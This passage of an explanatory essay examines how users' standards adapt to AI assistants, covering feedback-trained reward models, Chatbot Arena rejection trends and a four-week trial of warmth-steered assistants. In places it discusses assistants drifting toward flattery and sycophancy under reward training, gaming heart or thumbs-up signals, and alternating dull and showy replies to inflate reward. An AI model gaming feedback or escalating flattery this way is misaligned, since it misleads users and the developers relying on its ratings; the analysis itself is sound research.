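The algorithm alternated coupon sizes without being instructed to. Customers who had recently received a large coupon were less responsive to another, so it tended to move them to a smaller one. Much of the 4.5% gain came from working out who needed a discount at all, rather than from alternating.

Baek and colleagues also gave 150,000 customers random coupons for 11 days. People with a small coupon bought 30% more often if the best coupon of the previous four days had also been small, and 137% more often if the same was true of the previous seven days. The 137% figure is probably based on a handful of purchases, because fewer than one customer in a thousand bought anything on a given day and only about one in 128 would have had seven small coupons in a row. It deserves little trust, though the general direction is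 more believable. The best recent coupon also predicted purchases better than the average one, which suggests that a running average may be the wrong standard here.

They then worked out the best long-run plan for a customer who remembers the best offer of the last few days. There is always a best plan in which each worse offer lasts until the customer has forgotten the better one before it, and each better offer lasts a single day. With a three-day memory, the shop might offer 15% for three days, 12% for three days and 20% for one. Sometimes the best plan is one constant offer.

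Whether constant offers do best depends largely on how customers weigh gains against losses. In *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects*, Agrawal and Tang (2024) call customers loss-averse if a price above their reference price puts them off more than a price equally far below it attracts them. They cite earlier results for loss-averse customers whose memory of old prices fades as in the rule for A. These show that one fixed price earns almost as much as the best possible sequence of prices if demand without the reference effect is a straight line. This is the w > 1 case in the example above.

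Agrawal and Tang get a different answer when customers judge a price against the plain average of every price they have seen. The seller should then start with a high price and keep lowering it, whether customers are loss-averse or bargain-hunters. For an assistant, this would mean starting with poor answers and steadily improving them. In the illustrative model, if quality rises evenly from 0 to 10 over a long period, it stays at about twice its running average, and the reaction averages about 2.5 per round. The cap of 25 no longer applies, because each answer moves the standard less than the one before. Shoppers could plausibly have such a long memory because they can look up old prices online. Few people keep a record of old chatbot answers, so a fading memory seems the better assumption for assistants.

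### Three ways of collecting feedback

If developers collect only one round of ratings, users' later reactions never reach the system, so the assistant is likely to be too gushing from release and stay equally gushing, rather than escalate. If the raters were seeing each flourish for the first time, the reward model learns how appealing it is when new but not how quickly people tire of it.

Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not directly raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the assistant copying and amplifying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Because nobody's standard had moved, this kind of rise is not a sign of a treadmill.

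When a model is trained in repeated rounds, the raters who judge each new set of candidates are already used to the previous model. If they compare candidates in pairs, a general rise in their standards affects both equally and doesn't change which one they choose, but boredom with a particular style counts against the candidate that uses it more. Raters who have seen the same joke at the top of every reply for two months will probably favour a candidate without it. A style is therefore likely to win, become common, lose, and win again once raters have had a break from it. Reward models trained on old choices should also get worse at predicting new ones.

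Nie and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate on newer data. A model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 60.8% of annotators' choices in live chats in the September batch, but only 50.3% in October's and 50.0% in November's, no better than guessing. After retraining on the October data, the model predicted 64.4% of the choices in that batch.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the data, which is plausible because each batch came from conversations with a newer assistant. Changing tastes probably aren't the cause, because the model trained on everything up to December predicted the September choices slightly better than the September model had (64.4%). If annotators had come to dislike what they used to like, one model would have had trouble fitting both periods. The annotators also had to say whether a reply was a repetitive template, so Meta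 was already looking for overused phrases and didn't have to wait for raters to tire of them.

Adaptation can matter most with live signals, because the people reacting have their own history with the assistant. Han and colleagues labelled each reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't. A reply that bitterly disappointed a user got the same label as one the user didn't care about, so w is 0 and alternating between bad and good answers could in principle increase reward. To exploit this, however, a system would have to time its good answers for a particular user, and their reward model received at most ten turns of one conversation. The system might learn to follow a few dull replies with a showy one in the same chat, but not to spread disappointments over weeks. Developers can also collect negative signals. Nie and colleagues tried models that predicted thumbs-down reactions and written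 complaints.

Simpler distortions, which don't require users to tire of anything, are more likely. Nie and colleagues report that users tend to skip the thumbs-up when an assistant asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a reward model trained on thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions. Han and colleagues found that both of their versions trained on heart reactions ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. Nie and colleagues decided that such signals were too easy to game for direct training, and used them only to help rank candidate replies when selecting training data.

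Live tests can also pick up gains that later fade. Meta compared new versions with old ones over seven days. If standards rise for everyone, say because a rival releases a better model, both groups react less and the comparison is unaffected. But only the test group gets used to the new version, so its lead over the old one should shrink as they adapt. Suppose α = 0.2 for each answer and adaptation is complete. Someone who reads five answers a day has lost nearly all of the initial gain by the end of the week, while someone who has read only three answers still has about half of it. A one-week test could therefore overstate a new version's lasting appeal, especially to occasional users.

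The model yields these predictions:

| Feedback | Expected effect of fading satisfaction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One round of ratings | Appealing features may start out too strong, but don't grow after training ends | Fresh raters and long-term users like the same strength |
| Repeated paired comparisons | A general rise in standards changes nothing; overused styles lose, then win again after a rest | Raters' preferences between styles stay the same however often they see them |
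| Repeated absolute ratings with a target | Ratings of unchanged answers fall, and developers strengthen the output until they reach a ceiling, a prohibitive cost or a sustainable level | Ratings of unchanged answers hold steady |
| Live signals that record only pleasure | A new version's lead shrinks with use; uneven quality can beat steady quality if adaptation is strong | The lead is as large among heavy users after months as it was in the first week |

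### Strength, novelty and real improvement

A developer whose users have become harder to please can win them back with more of what they liked before, something different but no better, or more useful answers. All three count as a higher x in the equation r = x − A, and a star rating doesn't distinguish them either. An assistant that adds a second compliment, one that replaces compliments with jokes, and one that fixes its arithmetic could all rise from 4.0 to 4.3 stars.

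A developer can test for a novelty effect by showing the old and new versions to people who have used neither. Jokes and compliments are equally new to them, so if the jokes won only because regular users were tired of compliments, the advantage should disappear. A version that adds a second compliment might still win with these people, and a version with better arithmetic should too.

Telling strength from improvement requires a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, such as whether the sums are right or the code runs. How long the appeal lasts is a less reliable guide, because satisfaction can fade even when the improvement is real, as it did with the slum families' roofs.

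A developer can also check whether hedonic adaptation is causing the rise in warmth by comparing new users with long-term ones. If new users want just as much warmth, the earlier version was probably not warm enough.

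## Do people judge the same AI answers more harshly over time?

If people's standards rise as they use AI, they should reject an unchanged assistant's answers more often each month. But their preference between two answers shown side by side should stay the same, because a higher standard counts equally against both. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found both patterns in more than a million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The main doubt is whether visitors became stricter or started asking harder questions.

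### Complaints that a model "got dumber"

Users have accused almost every popular assistant of getting worse. In *I used to love Claude, but the latest models are slowly ruining it*, Grush (2026) complained that Anthropic's assistant was increasingly misreading requests and suspecting bad intentions behind them. We can't tell from a complaint like this whether the user's standards have risen, because the product may have changed too.

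Sometimes users complain that an AI has become worse because it has. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the company's tools. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. A bug then made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, so it became forgetful and repetitive. An instruction to keep replies short also made its code worse. At first, the company struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

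*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports on a similar investigation at OpenAI, where the team behind the company's coding assistant found no large fault that could explain a steady decline. The team did find small ones, such as a bug that made replies switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also running more sessions so long that the model had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, which makes it less accurate. Rising standards might explain some of the other complaints, but the team didn't measure users' standards.

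### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged models

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers and votes that the first is better, the second is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway it.

Chen and colleagues used the public log of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only pairs of frozen models, which are dated versions that vendors publish as unchanging and open models whose published files stay the same. They left out names such as "gemini-pro", behind which a vendor can substitute a newer model. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs. The frozen models were answering new prompts, so the study holds the models constant but not their answers.

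Their model of a verdict has three quantities: the quality the voter perceives in each answer, q(A) and q(B), and the voter's acceptance threshold, r. The voter says that both answers are bad if

max(q(A), q(B)) < r

and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 4 to a voter whose threshold is 5. The voter picks the first. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both. The voter would also reject both if the threshold stayed at 5 but a closer reading turned up a mistake that cut the first answer's value to 4.5. Chen and colleagues call the voter "pickier" in either case, because a vote can't distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny.

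For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. The average share was 17.1%. The estimate depends heavily on data from 2024, which make up 92% of the votes and show a rise of 1.91 points a month. Half of the votes are on pairs that visitors judged over about two months or less, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping ones. By August 2024, the estimated share was 17.8 points above its May 2023 level, an average rise of about 1.2 points a month.

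Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% for the group as a whole. The later votes came about five months after the earlier ones on average, so the rise was roughly 1.5 points a month.

Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that favoured one answer over the other, and this share showed no trend. A change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over those months is within the margin of error, while rejections rose by about 14 points. The share was less steady in 2023. It fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when few people were voting on a small set of early models, and recovered only partly.

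The extra rejections replaced decisive votes, while ties stayed at about 19%. This is slightly odd, because a rising threshold should also turn some ties into rejections. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) argues that ties depend more on the prompt than on how evenly matched the models are, since both models tend to succeed on easy prompts. If so, ties may have held steady because many tied answers would meet even a higher threshold.

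### Harder prompts, altered models or a new page

Chen and colleagues re-estimated the trend in ways that should shrink it towards zero if something other than the voters were responsible.

| Possible cause | Votes or method used | Rise in rejections (points a month) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Harder prompts | Adjusted for language, code, maths and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 | 0.15 |
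| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts without follow-ups | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Altered models | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Altered models | Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| New voting page | Trend between the 11 major changes to the page | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| New voting page | Trend between all 56 changes | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Different voters | Same voter over time | 1.90 | 0.13 |
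| Different voters | Same voter, same pair of models | 2.30 | 0.68 |

A company can change how it runs a frozen model, for instance by giving it new hidden instructions or a lower length limit. Such changes would often alter how much the model writes, so Chen and colleagues looked for models whose answers stayed the same length. They found only 8 among the 40 they checked, but rejections rose for those too. This test would miss a change that lowered quality without affecting length, but to explain the rise, such a change would have had to happen to many companies' models at around the same time.

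Changes to the voting page are a less likely explanation. Rejections jumped no more at major changes to the page's code than at arbitrary dates. One large jump remains unexplained. It occurred on 7 August 2024, when daily traffic rose by almost 30%. Excluding that final week lowers the main estimate to 1.56 points a month.

The most serious rival explanation is that prompts got harder, since visitors who learn what AI can do may well ask more of it. The log doesn't contain the prompts, only tags that an AI model assigned to them, such as whether a prompt was complex or needed specialist knowledge. Adjusting for these tags barely changed the trend, but two prompts with the same tags can differ greatly in difficulty, and the measured features of prompts and conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in votes. Repeated prompts would be a better test. For prompts that the log marks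 as common, the estimated rise was 1.61 points a month, but the standard error was 0.96, so the true rise could easily be zero.

Chen and colleagues also calculated how much the tags would have to miss for the trend to disappear. Assuming the unmeasured features of prompts biased the trend as strongly as the measured ones, prompts as a whole would have to explain about twelve times as much of the variation as the measured features do. That would be a large hidden shift, though not an impossible one. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a 2025 report from LMArena, which runs the site, found a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding. Part of that increase may come from a new classifier that recognises more hard prompts than the old one did.

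### Stricter voters and stricter newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because enthusiasts try it first and sceptics arrive later. To check for this, Chen and colleagues followed voters using the scrambled network addresses in the log. Among the 24,508 addresses that appeared over at least a month, rejections rose slightly faster than in the full sample. Votes also became harsher in a smaller group of addresses that judged the same pair of models more than a month apart. A household or office may share an address, so this isn't quite the same as following one person, but a changing pool of voters clearly can't explain the whole rise. These results don't rule out harder prompts as a cause, since returning visitors may also ask harder questions.

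Newcomers were stricter as well. On their first recorded vote, visitors who arrived in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject the same pair than visitors who arrived in May 2023. Some of these newcomers may have been returning visitors with new addresses. Experience on the site seems to matter less than the date, since in any month, votes from addresses with at least ten earlier votes were only 2.56 points more likely to be rejections.

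People therefore seem to arrive with a higher standard rather than acquire it by voting. Using a good assistant at work would raise someone's standard in this way, and Chen and colleagues interpret the result as an adaptation level built from experience of AI in general. But they had no record of which other assistants anyone had used. The average quality of Arena's models rose almost linearly over time, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. For example, advertising that promised too much could have raised the standards of people who had never used a better model.

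A contrast effect would make voters harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. Chen and colleagues could test this almost as an experiment, because the site chooses which models each visitor sees, and they found no such effect. When the better model in a voter's previous battle was 100 rating points stronger, enough to win about 64% of the time, the next vote was 0.11 points less likely to be a rejection (standard error 0.09).

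This suggests that the standard moves slowly. Over the months, rejections of the same pair rose by 7.32 percentage points for every 100-point rise in the average model's rating. Suppose that better models caused the whole increase, and that each battle moved a voter's standard a fifth of the way towards what the voter had just seen (α = 0.2 in the simple rule for a moving standard). A previous model rated 100 points higher should then raise the chance of a rejection by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect in the data is less than 0.1, so α would have to be about 0.01 or smaller. Such a slow change would hardly show up in a one-week product test, although people might tire of a particular joke or compliment much faster.

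Chen and colleagues propose a more direct experiment, in which people use either stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers, with a follow-up later. This would measure exposure and keep the prompts the same. Including answers with known mistakes could also help show whether people examine answers more closely or simply expect more from them. Recruiting ordinary users would help too, since people who visit a site to compare models may be unusually alert to progress.

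### Better models and the same rate of rejection

The models on Arena improved a lot during the study. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, including votes on models that weren't frozen. This looks like Brickman and Campbell's treadmill, with people raising their standards as the models improved.

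The rejection rates at the start and end of the period match partly by chance. August 2024 had the highest rejection rate of any month, and more than half of its votes came from the unexplained surge in the final week. The lowest monthly rate was 13.8%. The evidence that voters became harsher towards unchanged models is much stronger than the evidence that this offset all the progress in AI models.

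Later votes also suggest that people don't fully adapt to better answers. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) used Arena's data to examine battles between the top 25 models. Visitors rejected both answers in about 17–20% of these battles before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The rate fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, and to about 9% by early 2026. On difficult software tasks, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

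These models kept changing, so the figures can't show whether standards stopped rising or the models improved faster. Gostev thinks people's prompts and expectations have both become more demanding, which would make the fall more impressive. In that case, people had adapted to only part of the improvement. The rise that Chen and colleagues measured ended in August 2024, and no comparable estimate covers the years since.

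Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, had already argued that satisfaction would lag behind progress. They propose that satisfaction S depends on an assistant's capability C as

S = k · log(C) + b

where k and b are constants that depend on the context. Each doubling of capability then adds the same amount of satisfaction, however capable the assistant already is. But time doesn't appear in this formula, so on its own it predicts that people stay equally satisfied with an unchanged assistant forever. That is diminishing returns, not adaptation. The adaptation comes from a separate rule for the user's reference point, which has the same form as the simple rule for a moving standard. Ganuthula and colleagues support their argument with other people's research on income, new possessions and the adoption of technology. Their essay contributes a hypothesis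 about AI users but no measurements to test it.

### Correcting the drift with frozen models

Of the 18 frozen models with enough votes to study separately, 17 showed a significant rise in rejections. A company that tracked rejections of its own model could easily conclude that the product had gotten worse when voters had become stricter.

Chen and colleagues corrected for this by using the other frozen models as a reference. For example, voters might reject 12% of the pairs involving one model in January and 20% in June, an increase of 8 points. If rejections of pairs without that model rose by 7 points over the same months, only 1 point of the increase is specific to that model. Applied to all 18 models, this correction cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a downward trend.

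The correction works because nearly all models share the drift, which makes it unlikely that their makers were each degrading them separately. But the correction's success is not evidence about what caused the drift. Subtracting the shared trend would have worked just as well if every visitor had started asking harder questions.

Developers who train on absolute ratings have the same problem. If annotators accepted 70% of one assistant's answers in 2023, and stricter annotators accepted 70% of a much better assistant's answers in 2024, a reward model trained on both sets of labels would score the two assistants about equally. The next assistant would then get little extra reward for resembling the better one. The error could be large, because at 1.71 points a month, rejections of an unchanged pair would rise by about 21 points in a year. Even the slower average over the whole period implies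 a rise of about 14.

To avoid this, developers can record the date of every label and include some frozen models in each round of rating. Saved answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference, because they also hold the difficulty of the task constant. Chen and colleagues also recommend asking raters which answer in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable. Developers would still have to decide whether to remove the drift, since people may really need more from an assistant than they used to.

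Arena holds one model's score fixed at 1,114 and measures all the others relative to it. This keeps comparisons from different periods on a common scale, but it can't measure whether people find the answers acceptable.

Even comparisons between models can drift if analysts mishandle "both are bad" votes. The ratings that Chen and colleagues calculated count each of these votes as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and 64% of all votes are decisive. Its overall score is 61%, a lead of about 75 rating points. If stricter voters reduce the decisive share to 50%, its score falls to 58% and its lead to about 59 points, although nobody has changed their mind about which answer is better. Leaving out the indecisive votes avoids this. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* found that rating systems predicted battles better, by a relative 1–3%, when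 they ignored draws.

### Other ways in which raters change

Raters can become less accurate without raising their standards. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines people who each labelled 200 images in a session. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but for 18 of them it fell by more than 10 points between the first half and the second. If Arena's voters had become careless in this way, they would have picked the stronger model less reliably, and that didn't happen in 2024.

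A rater can also be inconsistent without becoming harsher. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each one, then repeated the task months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but gave many of the segments different labels.

The closest parallel to Arena's rising rejections is *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), in which only two annotators judged whether examples of antithesis, a rhetorical contrast, in research papers were annoying. One annotator labelled 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was done on a different day. The other annotator's rate was flat after the first fifth of the task. The examples appeared in random order, so the change affected every group of papers alike and distorted comparisons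 between them less. The stricter annotator saw 80 examples twice and changed two verdicts to "annoying" and none the other way, which is too few changes to show much.

A change of reviewer can have a larger effect than any of these. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. A second regular reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. The raw scores then levelled off, which made it look as if the agent had stopped improving. After adjusting for the reviewers' strictness, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period.

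They could make this adjustment because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches. But the adjustment assumes that each reviewer's strictness stayed constant. If both had become harsher together, as Arena's voters apparently did, the calculation would have counted the change as a decline in the agent. Support requests provided a check that didn't depend on the reviewers. Requests about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical issues.

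## What happens to the appeal of a warm assistant over weeks

Visitors to Chatbot Arena usually judge a new pair of anonymous models each time, so their votes can't show how a person's reaction to one assistant changes with use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured that change. About 2,000 people in the UK each talked to one assistant every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation. Some had a very warm assistant and others a cold one. The warm assistants were much more engaging at first, but they had lost most of that lead by the end of the month.

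### Setting the dose of warmth

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary warmth in fixed steps, as a pharmacologist varies the dose of a drug. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

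h′ = h + λv

Here h is the original activations, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The researchers add the whole vector when λ is 1, add half of it when λ is 0.5, and subtract it when λ is −1. When λ is 0, the model behaves as it normally would.

To find v, the researchers had AI models write thousands of test conversations, each with a warm reply and a cool reply to the same message. They then adjusted v until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cool ones more likely. The warm replies used humour, expressed emotions, claimed lived experiences and showed interest in building a relationship with the user. The cool replies were formal and distant.

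A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can undo it by asking for something else. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate test, 297 people noticed the differences in dose, and the replies remained coherent.

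But the vector changed more than warmth. The model's score on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, although the main trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. People who tired of the warm model could therefore have tired of its jokes, its professed feelings or its flattery.

### Four weeks of ratings

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). They also randomised whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes.

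Another 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool took part in a single-exposure study, in which they used the assistant in one session and answered further questions about a month later. The researchers randomised the dose, topic and memory in this study too, but not which of the two studies a person joined. Comparisons between warm and cool models are therefore experimental, but comparisons between a month of use and a single session could reflect existing differences between the two groups.

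The table compares the warm models (λ of 0.5 or 1) with the cool ones (−0.5 or −1) in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Warm minus cool | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 | Lead shrinks from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Benefit fades with warm models; no clear change with cool ones |
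| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Falls in all groups, fastest with warm models |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rises in all groups, fastest with warm models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after the month |

With each conversation, people rated the warm models 0.17 points less engaging and the cool models 0.19 points more engaging. From the first conversation to the twentieth, the warm models' ratings fell by about 3 points and the cool models' ratings rose by nearly 4. The rise for the cool models therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the change in the gap between them.

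This split is less certain than the change in the lead. If the daily surveys tired people and lowered all ratings by 0.1 points per conversation, people's real enjoyment of the warm models fell by only 0.07 points per conversation, and their enjoyment of the cool ones rose by 0.29. The lead would still shrink by the same amount, because the fatigue would lower both sets of ratings equally.

Dropout is unlikely to explain the results. The researchers paid people to take part, and 91% of those who began the conversations stayed to the end, with no difference between the groups. On a commercial service, people who got bored would leave, and the ratings of those who stayed could look steady even if the appeal was fading for most people.

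The stable helpfulness ratings suggest that people adapted to the assistant's manner without changing their minds about its usefulness. But people who discussed emotional matters came to rate the assistant as less helpful. Their helpfulness ratings fell by 0.28 points per conversation and averaged 4.3 points below those for policy conversations. These people initially liked their conversations 3.9 points more than people who discussed policy did, and found them 2.6 points more engaging, but both differences faded, though more slowly than the helpfulness ratings fell. Perhaps people began with the problems they most wanted to discuss and had less to gain from later conversations.

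### Does a moving standard explain the change?

The simple rule for a moving standard predicts what Kirk and colleagues found. Suppose people arrive with a standard A formed by ordinary assistants, which a warm model exceeds and a cool model falls short of. As the standard moves towards whatever a person is getting, the warm model pleases them less and the cool one disappoints them less. Habituation alone would predict that people tire of both models, or at least that they don't come to enjoy the cool one more.

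Helpfulness ratings barely changed, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that people learned to get more out of the cool model. If they had, one would expect them to find it more helpful as well.

The rule can fit the numbers in two ways. Adaptation may be partial and already finished, with people subtracting about 62% of their standard (φ = 0.62), in which case the lead would stay at about 4 points. Or adaptation may be complete but slow, with the standard moving 5% of the way in each conversation (α = 0.05), in which case the lead would fall to about 1.5 points after another 20 conversations. An eight-week trial could probably distinguish the two, but four weeks is too short.

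Either version fits the prediction that a new version's lead shrinks with use. A test that stopped after the first five conversations would have found an average lead of about 10 points, more than twice the lead at the end of the month.

The speed of adaptation also seems to depend on what people are judging. The standard of Arena's voters moved by 1% or less per battle, and better models may not have been the cause. People may get used to one assistant's personality much faster than they change their standard for an acceptable answer. But an Arena battle is shorter than a conversation of five or ten minutes, so the two speeds aren't strictly comparable.

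For an assistant trained on people's reactions, it matters more when only some features lose appeal than when all of them do. In this trial, warmth lost appeal while usefulness mostly didn't, so raters with a month's experience would reward warmth less than new raters do. By itself, this should make a system less warm if it keeps learning from experienced users.

### The strongest dose did worse

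Escalation requires people to respond well to a stronger dose of warmth. Kirk and colleagues found that they do, but only up to a point. People found the model most engaging at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5, and rated the warmest model, λ = 1, lower. Feelings of attachment and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked at the moderate dose. The study tested only five doses, so the position of the peak is approximate.

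The researchers doubt that garbled replies explain the drop, because people in the earlier test found the steered replies coherent. They suggest the cause is something like the uncanny valley, the discomfort people may feel when a robot looks almost human. An assistant that gushes, or talks about a childhood it never had, may go beyond what people will accept from a machine.

The cost model of escalation counted the harm done by an appealing feature separately from people's reaction to it. With warmth, some of the harm also lowers the engagingness rating. Training a system on that rating alone would therefore discourage warmth as high as λ = 1, even if nobody checked the system's accuracy. The system might still become warmer than typical assistants are now. The median model released in 2025 had a warmth equivalent to λ = 0.28, and released models have been getting warmer.

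The most appealing dose of warmth could still change as people adapt. In the cost model, someone used to moderate warmth wants more than a newcomer does, so the best dose rises for a while. The trial couldn't test this because each person received the same dose throughout. A month with the warmest model didn't make it the favourite, and Kirk and colleagues report that too much warmth backfires, especially over longer periods. But a sudden large dose may put people off when a gradual increase would not.

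Researchers could test this by raising the dose from 0.5 to 0.75 for half of the moderate group in the third week. If that half's ratings jumped and then faded, a system could raise its ratings by escalating, at least for a while. If they fell at once, the peak would be a real barrier to escalation.

### Liking less but wanting more

Berridge and Robinson found that liking and wanting can diverge in rats. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar divergence in people using AI. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the assistant, and wanting mainly by how much people agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

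This sadness rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warm models. The gap between the warm and cool groups widened by roughly 3 points over the month, although the statistical evidence for this is borderline (p = 0.045). People who had used warm models also said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Among people who had only a single session, the dose made no clear difference to this answer a month later.

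The sadness rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily access to the assistant, so it is hard to tell whether they were growing more attached or reacting to the study ending. Sadness is also a different kind of evidence from the rats' wanting, because it is a feeling and the wanting was seen in their behavior.

At the end, the researchers measured behaviour by telling participants that the servers would shut down and letting them either say goodbye to the assistant or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, yet 44% did so. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session, though this comparison isn't randomised. Within the four-week trial, participants said goodbye most often to moderately warm models, but no more often to warm models as a group than to cool ones, because many also said goodbye to the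 coldest model. Some of them may have regretted it, as 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other levels of warmth.

Opponent-process theory predicts this combination of fading pleasure and growing unhappiness afterwards. But it doesn't explain the results for the cool models, which people found more engaging over time even as their sadness at the end of the week increased.

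Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% who wanted the assistant more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would be in that group by chance if the two trends were unrelated. In most people, liking and wanting moved together. The main classification counts any rise or fall, however small.

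The randomised comparison is more informative. Roughly 25% of people who used warm models showed the dependency profile, compared with 21% of those who used cool ones, which is one more case for every 23 people. The p-value was 0.025 in a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual cut-off. Among people who had emotional conversations with a warm model, there was one more case for every 11 people than among those who discussed policy with a cool model.

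Warm models could produce even this difference without increasing wanting. Liking ratings for warm models started higher and so fell more often, which alone would put more people in the dependency group. A person would count if their rating slipped from 80 to 77 while they became slightly sadder at the end of each week, even if they still liked the assistant a great deal. At the end of the month, people on average still found the warm models more engaging than the cool ones.

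The month of warm conversation had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health, and the margins of error exclude all but small effects. People randomly assigned to discuss emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers then compared both groups with the single-exposure study and concluded that policy conversations may have helped while emotional ones made no difference. This comparison wasn't randomised, so the evidence that emotional conversations did no harm is weaker.

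Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The researchers paid participants to keep coming back, so use during the trial couldn't show how much people wanted the chatbot. Four weeks after the study, when the payments had stopped, 22% of the chatbot group who answered said they had continued at all, compared with 62% of the game group. Wordle may be unusually hard to give up, but the result counts against a strong and widespread pull towards companion chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that similarly found the evidence falls short of showing true attachment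 or a distinct behavioural addiction.

The possible split between wanting and liking still matters when an assistant is rewarded for users' reactions. A company that rewards its assistant for bringing users back would be rewarding how much they want to use it, whereas one that uses ratings would be rewarding how much they like it. If wanting and liking diverge even slightly, the company that rewards return visits could keep strengthening a feature that its users enjoy less and less.

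### When satisfaction holds or rises

Reactions faded in some of the other studies that measured them repeatedly, but not in all. In a 2021 experiment by Croes and Antheunis, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. They found it less socially attractive over time and told it less about themselves. Most participants were students, according to Tilburg University, where the researchers worked. Mitsuku was far less capable than current assistants, and people may have tired of it because they soon saw everything it could do.

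In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to discuss personal matters, while 60 others used AI as usual. Over five weeks, satisfaction rose by 17.9% in the first group and 6.6% in the second, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Attachment to the assistant also rose, but dependence on it showed no clear change.

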